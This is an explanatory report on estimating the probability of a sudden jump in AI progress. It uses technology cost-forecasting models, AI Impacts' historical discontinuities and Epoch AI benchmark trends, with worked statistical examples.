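# Estimating the probability of a sudden jump in AI progress from the noise in past trends

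## What the estimate is and what goes into it

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. Transistors and solar panels have become cheaper in this way for decades, with some years better than the trend and some worse. The main measures of progress in artificial intelligence behave similarly, so researchers can use the size of past deviations to estimate the chance of a very large one, called a jump. In a jump, progress within a stated period exceeds the trend's prediction by several years' worth of ordinary progress. For example, a three-year jump within one year means that four years' worth of ordinary progress happens in that year.

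The computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard kept by the research group Epoch AI. Fitting three extra years of that growth into one year would multiply the computation by 625 instead of 5.

People who build safeguards or write rules for AI have to guess which models they will face in a year or two, and they usually rely on the trend. A jump would leave them much less time than they had planned for. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collects abrupt advances in the history of technology, partly because advanced AI that arrives with a large jump is arguably more likely to shift power, to come sooner than predicted and to be dangerous. In that case, research should focus more on how people could prepare or get a warning than on when present trends will reach human level. AI Impacts'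 *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that some scenarios, such as one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, arguably require a large jump, so how much planning they deserve depends on how likely a jump is.

Some economic models predict that AI systems able to do AI research would compress many years of progress into months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that AI developers also see this as something to monitor and prepare for. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, includes such a jump in its Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold in the 2026 version is AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one, which in the terms above is a jump of one year within one year. An amendment that April clarified that this means progress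 in overall AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that at this threshold the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap of safety work. How much to spend on preparing before then depends on how likely the jump is.

Farmer and Lafond (2015) argue in *How predictable is technological progress?* that planners need to know the probabilities of different outcomes, and that a single-number forecast can be dangerous if they take it too seriously. Traders in financial markets routinely put odds on large price moves. An option is a contract whose payoff depends on where a price ends up, so its value depends on how likely a big move is. The Minneapolis Fed's *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities* uses option prices to give policymakers, for example, the odds of a 20 percent rise in the S&P 500 stock index over the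 coming year.

The analogy with market-based probabilities is limited. The odds of an AI jump come from past fluctuations, not from traders' bets. Market-based probabilities are also "risk-neutral", meaning they combine the likelihood of an event with how valuable resources would be if it happened. A crash that leaves everyone short of money therefore gets more weight than its likelihood alone would justify. The AI estimate is meant to measure only likelihood, so whoever uses it still has to decide how much harm a jump would do.

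### A trend and its noise in six numbers

Suppose a hypothetical machine's performance, measured once a year, is 1, 8, 8, 32, 512 and 1,024. On an ordinary chart, the last two points dwarf the rest. The series is easier to read as the number of doublings from the starting value, which is the base-2 logarithm: 0, 3, 3, 5, 9 and 10. Exponential growth multiplies performance by the same factor each year, which adds the same number of doublings, so it becomes a straight line.

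| Year | Performance | Doublings | Trend line | Residual | Change in doublings over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 32 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 512 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The line that best fits the doublings rises by two a year, so the machine's performance quadruples in a typical year. The yearly changes also average two, and this average is the drift, μ. The drift is negative for a cost that falls over time. A residual is an observed value minus the trend line's value at that date. In year 4 the machine was at nine doublings and the line was at eight, so the residual was +1.

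Volatility, K, measures how much the yearly changes scatter around the drift. The changes in the table differ from the drift of two by +1, −2, 0, +2 and −1. Their standard deviation is the square root of 10/4, or about 1.58 doublings. Dividing by the drift gives the volatility ratio, c = K/|μ| ≈ 0.79, so a typical yearly shock is worth about nine and a half months of progress. Using base-10 logarithms would shrink μ and K by the same factor and leave c unchanged. Because c does not depend on the units, it can be used to compare progress in computer chips, solar panels and language models.

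In a jump of three years, this machine would gain six doublings beyond its usual two, a deviation of 3.8 times the volatility. The largest deviation in the table is two doublings, or 1.3 times the volatility. Because the data contain nothing close to the jump, its probability depends on the tail, the part of the distribution that covers rare and large deviations, and the shape of the tail is an assumption. If the shocks follow a Gaussian bell curve with exactly this drift and volatility, the chance of the jump in any one year is about 1 in 13,500. A heavy tail, which shrinks more slowly than a Gaussian's, can make the jump far more likely while fitting the same six numbers about as well.

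There is a second assumption, about what happens after a shock. Write *y* for the logarithm of performance and *t* for the year. A trend-stationary model has the form

*y*ₜ = *y*₀ + μ*t* + *e*ₜ

where *e*ₜ is a fresh random deviation each year. The trend line is fixed and last year's deviation has no effect on this year's. A random walk with drift has the form

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here each year's progress starts from the level reached the year before. The shock *n*ₜ affects the level permanently, and later shocks add to it.

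In year 4 of the table, the machine gained four doublings, twice the usual number. In a trend-stationary model, this was a value below the trend line followed by one above it, and the forecast for year 5 is back on the line, at ten doublings. In a random walk, the extra progress is permanent, and the forecast is the nine doublings so far plus the usual two, or eleven. The machine reached ten, as the trend-stationary model forecast, but a random walk with one poor year would give the same result. Real data are often little better for telling the two models apart. Farmer and Lafond note that most of their series, many only 15 or 20 points long, are much too short for the standard statistical test to be effective.

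The choice of model matters much more for longer forecasts. In the trend-stationary model, the typical gap between the machine and its trend line is about one doubling, whether the forecast is for one year ahead or nine. In the random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of time, from 1.6 doublings after one year to 3.2 after four and 4.7 after nine. (All these figures leave out the error in estimating the drift.) The models also differ in what follows a jump. In a random walk the technology stays three years ahead of its old schedule, whereas in a trend-stationary model it loses that lead. A series of records can never fall, so it loses the lead by stalling, with no new record until the trend line has caught up.

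### The AI series

Three kinds of series can replace the invented machine. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Epoch AI, it grows because developers run more chips in parallel, train for longer and buy better processors. Its fivefold yearly growth is a drift of 0.7 powers of ten per year on a log scale, or one doubling every 5.2 months. Compute is an input, so it measures the effort behind a model rather than what the model can do.

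Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given performance. If a model needs a tenth of the compute that an earlier model of equal ability needed, efficiency has risen tenfold. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they have to infer it by comparing models that differ in both compute and ability, which requires a common scale of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and members of a Google DeepMind safety team, builds such a scale and uses it to estimate the rate of algorithmic improvement and to look for rapid accelerations.

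The third kind of measure, benchmarks, tracks what models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and it stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, a model scores higher on this scale for doing better on harder benchmarks. The index needs no logarithm because its trend is already roughly straight. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

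Residuals on the ECI can be read the same way as those in the table. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, when the fitted line was at 141.0. That put it 1.7 points ahead, or about six weeks of progress. A three-year jump would add 42 points to the usual yearly gain of 14. The record rose by only 26 points in the 21 months from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

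The other benchmark measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended, and it is based mostly on software tasks. Time horizons grow roughly exponentially, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits a trend to their logarithm.

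### The steps of the estimate

The method draws on statistical forecasts of technology costs and on a collection of historical jumps. Farmer and Lafond model the costs of 53 technologies as random walks with drift and test the forecasts against what happened. AI Impacts looks for abrupt advances and expresses each in years of progress at past rates. The cost series show how large ordinary fluctuations are, but a record of 15 or 20 years will rarely contain a once-in-a-century event. AI Impacts' collection has many extreme events, but it was drawn from trends that looked likely to contain them, so it gives at best a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur. An estimate for AI can use the cost series to measure ordinary fluctuations and the collection to check the probability it assigns to extreme jumps.

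In order, the steps are these:

1. State the jump. This means choosing a measure, a window, a size and the earlier rate that defines a "year of progress". On the ECI, three years is 42 points at the rate since September 2024 but only 18 at the rate of the non-reasoning models, which was 6 points a year.
2. Put the series on a scale where its trend is straight, and fit the drift. The choice is how much history to use. After a trend break, a lasting change in the drift, older data describe a pace that no longer holds.
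3. Measure the noise. The forecaster chooses between a random walk and a trend-stationary model. There is also the question of whether to rely on the few years of AI data or to borrow a volatility ratio from technologies with longer records.
4. Remove measurement error, the scatter that comes from how people measure a quantity and not from progress itself. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for o1-mini, for instance, is five points wide, or more than four months of progress. The choice is how much of the scatter to put down to this.
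5. Choose the tail: Gaussian, or something heavier.
6. Calculate the probability. With a random walk and a one-year window, a jump of J years is a shock at least J/c times the volatility, which for the invented machine is 3/0.79, or 3.8. In a longer window the shocks add up.
7. Combine the measures. If one of them jumps, the others may jump with it, and the forecaster has to choose a strength for this link. For the most extreme jumps it goes by the name of tail dependence.
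8. Allow for AI that speeds up AI research. Such a feedback could raise the drift itself, and noise from years when people did nearly all the research carries little information about it. The forecaster has to decide how much probability to add.
9. Test the result with hindcasts, which are forecasts made from past data only, as if at an earlier date, and then scored against what happened. The choice is which dates to start from and how far ahead to look, and short AI series leave few options for either.

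## Deciding what counts as a jump

A probability of a jump is only useful if people can later agree whether the jump happened. So besides the measure, the window and the earlier rate, the definition has to specify which models count and whether a gain must last. These choices can double or halve the measured size of the same event.

### How AI Impacts measured past jumps

AI Impacts faced the same questions for dozens of technology trends, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes its rules as of December 2019. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of abrupt change. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora or from a bounty, and others from image searches for graphs with sudden steps. For each suggestion, they looked for measures with usable data. If someone had suggested that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, the researchers might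 have looked for data on the hooks' strength, their cost and the number of fish one hook could catch.

At each data point, a researcher judged what trend the earlier points formed, by default a straight line or an exponential curve. Researchers tended to treat a series as linear if it did not bend upwards and as exponential if the case was ambiguous. When progress sped up, they kept the old rate after one surprising point and started a new trend after two in a row. They calculated the past rate as the average yearly progress between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, not as the slope of a best-fitting line.

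AI Impacts measured a discontinuity by dividing the progress since the previous data point by the past rate of progress, then subtracting the years that had passed. Suppose a measure has been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the past rate, and it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it is at least ten years and "large" if it is at least a hundred. It is "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. A departure from the trend line is less surprising when the data are sparse or scattered.

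This example also contains a jump of 95 years within a five-year window, since both definitions subtract the progress that was expected anyway. But AI Impacts has no fixed window and uses the time since the last data point. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, AI Impacts records no discontinuity, while a fixed one-year window gives a jump of 99 years. AI Impacts also measures from the last data point, as a forecaster would under a random walk with drift. Under a trend-stationary model, the forecaster would measure from the trend line instead.

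The size of a jump can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it compared the SS Great Eastern, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, with the largest ships of the Royal Navy. An exponential trend in the size of those ships puts the Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of its time. A hyperbolic trend, which fits the naval data well enough to leave no ten-year discontinuities in them, puts it 11 or 13 years ahead.

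The collection covers 38 trends in 21 case studies. One event can cause several discontinuities. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, broke the trends for both passengers and military payloads.

| | Discontinuities | Trends with at least one | Events responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial (10 years or more) | 88 | 20 | 63 |
| Large (100 years or more) | 39 | 15 | 29 |
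| Large and robust | 14 | 12 | 10 |

On average, a trend had one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, and 1.4 percent of new data points produced one. These rates are only a rough upper bound, because people asked to suggest trends tend to remember dramatic cases. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 technology trends contain a large jump, and a call for suggestions brings in 15 of those 20 along with 25 smooth trends. Researchers would then find jumps in 15 out of 40 trends, or 38 percent, when the true share is 2 percent. Nobody knows how many smooth trends went unmentioned, so the true rates could be far below the bound. The bound could also be too low, since AI Impacts studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

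Two of the series concern AI, and neither shows a ten-year discontinuity. One is the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other is the error rate in image recognition, which showed no such jump when AlexNet, an early success of deep learning, won a contest in 2012, though that comparison rests on only two earlier years of results. A ten-year threshold is too coarse to be much use for today's AI. Ten years of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 64 points even at the slower rate before reasoning models, while the record rose by only 36 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

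### The earlier rate: OpenAI's o1

Epoch AI fits one line to the non-reasoning models that set records, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the reasoning models that followed. When OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024, it scored 142.7 points, 8.4 more than the non-reasoning line's 134.3. That line rises by 6.4 points a year, so o1 was 1.3 years ahead of it. At the reasoning line's rate of 14.2 points a year, the same gap equals only 0.6 years of progress.

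The old rate is better for measuring how far o1 exceeded the progress that people had reason to expect in 2024. The later rate is more useful for comparing o1 with a jump that might happen now, because AI now progresses more in a year than it did then.

The 1.3-year lead relies on some hindsight, because the non-reasoning line is based partly on two models released after o1, which make it steeper. A line through only the eight earlier record-setters rises by 5.4 points a year and puts o1 9.3 points ahead, or 1.7 years.

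AI Impacts' method gives a different result, because o1 was not OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI had released o1-mini three months earlier, and it scored 136.6 points, 4.0 points above the non-reasoning line. Between GPT-4 and o1-mini, the record rose by an average of 7.0 points a year. o1 added another 6.0 points, which would have taken 0.87 years at that rate. It took 0.26 years, so the jump was 0.6 years. The same calculation gives a jump of 2.0 years for o1-mini, because the record had been rising by only 3.0 points a year until then.

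| Model | Measured from | Earlier rate (points a year) | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Non-reasoning line | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| o1 | Non-reasoning line | 14.2 (later rate) | 0.6 |
| o1 | Line through the eight models before o1 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| o1 | Previous record, o1-mini | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| o1-mini | Previous record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The figure for o1-mini is sensitive to the score of GPT-4, the first point in the series, which has a 90 percent interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's score were at the bottom of that range, the earlier rate would be 7.3 points a year and the jump would be only 0.7 years.

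Reference rates also change when researchers revisit the data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the acceleration to April 2024 and put it at 90 percent. The newer analysis separates reasoning from non-reasoning models, which moves the start of the faster trend to September and makes the rate more than double. The simplest way to keep the reference rate from shifting is to tie it to fixed calendar years, as Anthropic does in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

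### Which quantity, and whose models

A technology can leap ahead on one measure and barely move on another. According to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but were not clearly more cost-effective. Single features of products, such as the size of a ship, jumped much more often than measures of overall performance. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 substantial discontinuities each, while the six overall measures averaged 0.3. A broad index of AI ability is more like those overall measures than a single benchmark is, so it should probably jump less.

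Measures of progress give different results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch index, which draws mostly on internal benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reads the model's result on that version as about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put the model roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps.

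But a difference in tasks can hardly explain the gap, because the outside estimate came from rescaling Anthropic's own scores. A more likely reason is that Anthropic's trend includes only its own models, whereas Epoch AI's record also includes competitors' models, so Anthropic could jump above its own trend without the field as a whole jumping. Todd also notes that Anthropic had been lagging on the index and may just have caught up.

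Ability in a single domain can jump as well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found a major advance in writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack. People who defend computer networks would do better to forecast cyber capabilities than the general index.

Counting unreleased models can change an estimate of the trend. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Nine days later it put Claude Opus 4.7 on general release and conceded that this model trailed Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Epoch AI's table has no score for Mythos Preview, so on the public record the lead passed that spring from one OpenAI model to the next. When METR assessed progress at Anthropic in November 2026, it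 arrived at a higher figure than the company did, mainly because it included newer unreleased models, according to a summary by Globaia.

Some risks, such as a model speeding up its developer's own research, depend on when the company starts using the model internally. Outsiders learn about internal models late or never, so past trend data mostly omit them. A jump probability estimated from the noise in those data therefore applies only to released models. If a company holds back a strong model for a year and then releases it, the public data will show a jump even though nothing sudden happened inside the company.

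### The window, and whether the gain must last

A high speed over a short period is not yet a large jump. If progress runs at *r* times its earlier rate for *w* years, the jump is

*J* = (*r* − 1) × *w*

Anthropic fitted two straight segments to its index and found that the later one was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the bend was. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. Over the two months until Mythos Preview, that produced a jump equal to about six and a half months of extra progress at the earlier rate. With the bend at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and the jump is just under four months. Even at 67.4 points a year, it would have taken almost four months to gain one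 extra year of progress.

A window of a single release or three months lets a forecaster notice a jump early, but the result depends heavily on release dates. A one-year window is less sensitive to them and closer to the period that people plan for, but it mixes one-off gains with lasting changes in speed. On 11 September 2024, the day before OpenAI released o1-mini, the best score on Epoch AI's index was 130. A year later it was 150. At the old rate of 6.4 points a year, that gain would have taken about 3.1 years, so it counts as a jump of 2.1 years, larger than the jump for o1 itself. At the new rate of 14.2 points a year, the jump is only 0.4 years. Forecasters who kept the old rate indefinitely would record a jump of 1.2 years in every ordinary year of the new trend. To avoid this, AI Impacts starts a new trend after two surprising points.

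AI Impacts counts a gain as a discontinuity even if it does not last. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, counts as a discontinuity of 2,085 years in the speed of messages, although it worked for only about a month and its successor came eight years later. *Over eight months of progress in two* treats Mythos Preview as a probable outlier and notes that Opus 4.7 was back on Anthropic's earlier trend. This is weak evidence that the gain was temporary, because Anthropic had both models at the same time and Opus 4.7 was the weaker one.

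If a brief lead is enough to do harm, the forecaster should count it. For budgets and staffing, it makes more sense to measure the excess over the trend at the end of the window. A model that puts the record half a year ahead of the trend in January then adds nothing to the excess if no model beats it until July and progress follows the old trend after that. On Epoch AI's index, a three-year jump in this sense means that the best released model at the end of a year scores at least 56 points more than the best one at the start of that year.

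### Records and repeated searches

The usual series for AI is a running maximum, which includes only models that beat every earlier one and stays flat between them. The 13 reasoning models on Epoch AI's record list came 16 to 104 days apart, with gains of 0.3 to 6.0 points from one to the next.

Periodic model releases can make smooth progress look like a series of jumps. Suppose ability inside AI companies rises by 14 points a year, but they release a model only every six months. Each release then raises the record by 7 points. A three-month window that includes a release shows a gain of 7 points instead of the expected 3.5, and the extra 3.5 points look like a jump of a quarter of a year's progress. The next window shows no gain. The effect disappears over a full year, and AI Impacts' method also removes it by subtracting the time since the last record.

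Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* deals with this problem by preparing the data in several ways. One version carries the best score forward from day to day, and another draws a straight line between records, so that more frequent releases do not automatically look like faster progress. A third uses only the main numbered releases of three companies. All versions led to the same broad conclusions, but none of them turns a record into an ordinary random series. A year without a new record counts as zero progress, however weak that year's models were. This cuts off the downward noise, so a symmetric Gaussian is at best an approximation.

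Searching through many measures also turns up jumps that mean little. If each of twenty independent measures has a 1 percent chance of a jump in any year, the chance that at least one of them jumps is 18 percent in one year and 87 percent over ten years. Real AI measures tend to move together, which lowers these figures, but trying more window lengths or starting dates raises the odds of finding a jump by chance. AI Impacts excluded jumps that anyone determined enough could construct, such as one in the amount of seltzer that a grocery store delivered to a researcher's street around the time her household discovered that it was the cheapest.

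The best safeguard is to choose the measure, window and rate before looking at the results. Epoch AI did this when it compared forecasting models at several horizons but decided beforehand that the six-month horizon would be the main one. Anthropic used another safeguard for Mythos Preview, recalculating its index at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it appeared. Anthropic still says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable set could make the new model look stronger or weaker. A planner who would act on a jump in any of several measures can define the event that way from the start, but a jump in at least one of them is more likely than a jump in any particular one.

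## Fitting a trend and its noise to past technologies

Once a forecaster has defined a jump, its probability depends on how much progress normally varies from year to year. AI's own record is a poor guide to this variation because the current trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index contains only two full yearly changes, too few to estimate the spread reliably. Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem because their cost series were short. They assumed that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in drift and volatility, which let them test the process on all the series at once.

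### From yearly changes to a forecast error

The basic model is the random walk with drift, *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ, where *y* is now the natural logarithm of a technology's unit cost. The shocks *n* are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. On this scale, a drift μ of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10 percent a year.

Farmer and Lafond estimate both parameters from the last *m* yearly changes. The estimated drift, μ̂, is the average change:

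μ̂ = (*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋ₘ) / *m*

The values in between cancel out, so only the first and last costs in the window affect the estimate. The estimated volatility, K̂, is the standard deviation of the changes around that average:

K̂² = Σ(yearly change − μ̂)² / (*m* − 1)

A forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest cost and adds τ years of estimated drift. Its error comes partly from new shocks. These are independent, so their variances add up to τ*K*² after τ years. The rest comes from the estimated drift, which is an average of *m* noisy changes and therefore has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats this mistake every year, which makes the resulting error τ times as large after τ years and its variance τ² times as large. The total variance is *K*²*A*, where

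*A* = τ + τ²/*m*

With five past changes, *A* is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, and most of that comes from the new shock. For a forecast 20 years ahead, *A* is 100, and uncertainty in the drift accounts for 80 of that. Over the short windows that matter for AI jumps, a small error in the drift therefore has little effect on the forecast.

An error in the estimated volatility has a larger effect. If forecasters knew *K*, they could divide the forecast error by *K*√*A* and get a standard Gaussian variable, but they have only the estimate K̂. When the last five changes happen to be similar, K̂ is too low, and an ordinary shock looks extreme. The ratio K̂²/*K*² is distributed like a chi-squared variable divided by its *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. (Estimating the drift uses up one of the *m* changes.) A standard Gaussian variable divided by the square root of such a quantity follows Student's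 t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian's. So the forecast error divided by K̂√*A* follows a Student t with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom.

The expected squared error, measured in units of K̂², grows by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). The error doubles with five past changes, rises by 15 percent with sixteen, and has no finite value with three or fewer. The invented machine from the start of the report has five yearly changes. Allowing for uncertainty in its drift and volatility raises the chance of a three-year jump within one year from 1 in 13,500 to about 1 in 78, even though each shock is still Gaussian.

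In real cost series, good years also tend to follow good years. The extended model carries part of each shock over into the next year:

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = μ + *v*ₜ + θ*v*ₜ₋₁

If θ is 0.63, the value that best matched the forecast errors, successive yearly changes have a correlation of 0.45. After a year with one extra year of progress, a forecaster should then expect almost half a year of extra progress in the next. Farmer and Lafond keep the same simple forecast, but the error factor *A* becomes

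*A*′ = [(1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²)(τ + τ²/*m*) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

With a long history, θ = 0.63 leaves the expected one-year error unchanged, because *K* already includes the part of the shock carried over from the year before. Over two years, the correlation between yearly shocks makes the expected squared error 45 percent larger. Over long horizons, the expected squared error is about 90 percent larger, so a typical error is 38 percent larger. Autocorrelation therefore affects the chance of a jump within one year mainly when the previous year was already surprising.

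Autocorrelation in the noise, measured by θ, can change a forecast considerably over longer periods. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, to calculate a 5 percent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. With the same drift and volatility but θ = 0, the chance is 1.3 percent.

### The test on 53 technologies

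Most of the data come from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including transistors, industrial chemicals, wind turbines and Japanese beer. They dropped 13 whose improvement they could not distinguish from chance at the 10 percent level. The data for the other 53 add up to about 1,000 years.

For every year with enough history, the researchers fitted the drift and volatility to the previous five changes and forecast the cost in each later year for which they had data. This produced 8,212 hindcasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. Five changes is a small sample, but a longer window would have left fewer forecasts to check. Because hindcasts from neighbouring years share much of their data, their errors are not independent. The researchers therefore simulated thousands of artificial datasets with series of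 the same lengths, made the same forecasts on them and checked whether the real errors fell within the range of the simulated errors.

| θ | Where the value comes from | Comparison with the real errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent shocks | Predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones | Strongly rejected |
| 0.25 | Weighted average of estimates from the individual series | Predicted errors too small, most clearly one to six years ahead | Rejected (p-values of 0.1 to 1.1 percent) |
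| 0.63 | Chosen to match the forecast errors | Close at nearly all horizons | Not rejected (p-values of 16 to 21 percent) |

The last version fits well partly because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit these same errors. Still, that single number had to fit 20 horizons at once, and the errors also followed the predicted Student t distribution.

The researchers could not explain why the individual series gave a much lower estimate of θ than the forecast errors did. Many of the recorded costs are yearly averages, and averaging alone gives a plain random walk a θ of about 0.27. That nearly equals the lower estimate, so the higher one may compensate for something missing from the model, such as changes in the drift. Those changes cannot have been very large or common, though, because when the researchers lengthened the window from four to sixteen changes, forecasts improved about as much as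 they should if drift and volatility stay constant. For AI, this favors using all the available history unless there is a clear trend break.

The model fits worst one and two years ahead, the horizons that matter most for a jump. Real errors at those horizons were larger than even the version with θ = 0.63 predicted, and the one-year error was at the edge of the simulated range. Heavy-tailed shocks could cause this, since in Farmer and Lafond's simulations such shocks raised errors mostly at short horizons. But the researchers found little sign of heavy tails in the forecast errors overall. They also could not establish that the model is correctly specified. They think it unlikely that every technology has the same θ, but the series are too short to estimate a separate one for each.

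### Faster technologies have larger shocks

Comparing the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the speed of improvement:

*K* ≈ 0.02 + 0.76|μ|

The line explains 87 percent of the variation in volatility (R² = 0.87). For a fast-improving technology, the constant has little effect, so the volatility ratio *c* = *K*/|μ| is close to 0.76. A typical yearly shock then equals about nine months of progress. If AI follows the same pattern, a forecaster can estimate its noise from its speed, without a long record of AI's fluctuations.

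Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect the pattern, but they suggest that investors may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. Suppose progress comes in equal steps at random times, with *N* steps in an average year. The volatility ratio is then 1/√*N*, so a ratio of 0.76 corresponds to 1.7 steps a year. A technology that speeds up by taking more steps gets a lower ratio, while one that takes bigger steps keeps the same ratio. In this model, the fast technologies in the data differ from the slow ones mainly in the size of their steps.

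The same ratio converts a jump into standard deviations. Within one year, *J* extra years of progress require a shock of *J*|μ|, which in units of the volatility is

*J*|μ| / *K* = *J* / *c*

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Size of drift | Volatility | *c* | Three extra years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 6.3 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 5.4 |
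| Laser diodes | 30% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 3.7 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 3.6 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 3.0 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A three-year jump is thus a far more extreme event for transistors than for DNA sequencing, even though both improve quickly. The tail of the noise distribution determines how much less likely the jump is for transistors. If the forecaster must estimate the drift, or chooses a window of several years, the deviation becomes *J*/(*c*√*A*), and *A*′ replaces *A* where shocks carry over.

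The slope of 0.76 depends heavily on the first five technologies in the table, because all the others in the dataset have drifts of 0.12 or less. The five ratios average 0.73 but range from 0.48 to 0.99, so the line's close fit makes the relationship look tighter than it is for fast technologies.

Some AI series also change faster than anything in the data. Training compute grows fivefold a year, which is a drift of 1.61 in natural logarithms, almost twice that of DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a power law, *K* ≈ 0.51|μ|^0.72, which describes the 53 technologies somewhat less well than the straight line. At the speed of training compute, the straight line gives a ratio of *K* to |μ| of 0.77, which makes a three-year jump 3.9 standard deviations. The power law gives a ratio of 0.44, which makes the same jump 6.8 standard deviations. A forecaster cannot apply either formula directly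 to the Epoch Capabilities Index, because index points are not logarithms of a cost, and can only borrow a value for *c*.

### Whether production data reduce the noise

Some of the noise might come from changes in production. According to Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If so, a year of unusually rapid production should bring an unusually large fall in cost, and a forecaster who knew about the production would be less surprised by the fall.

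In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested this on 51 of the same technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. Their model replaces the constant drift with a multiple of that year's growth in experience:

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = ω(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁) + ηₜ

Here *x* is the logarithm of cumulative production, ω is the strength of the learning effect and η is the shock. The hindcasts used the true future values of production, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, they were only slightly better than forecasts from the time trend alone, and the two methods usually made errors of similar size in the same direction. Adding production data reduced the unexplained volatility from 0.383 to 0.380 for DRAM and from 0.240 to 0.226 for transistors, but raised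 it from 0.314 to 0.364 for hard disks.

Production data help so little because cumulative production grows steadily. An unusual year changes the cumulative total much less than it changes that year's output. For DRAM, for instance, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.25 for production but only 0.13 for cumulative production. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate *r*, the learning effect adds the same amount every year. Wright's law then becomes a random walk with drift μ = ω*r*, and no data on costs and production can distinguish the two models.

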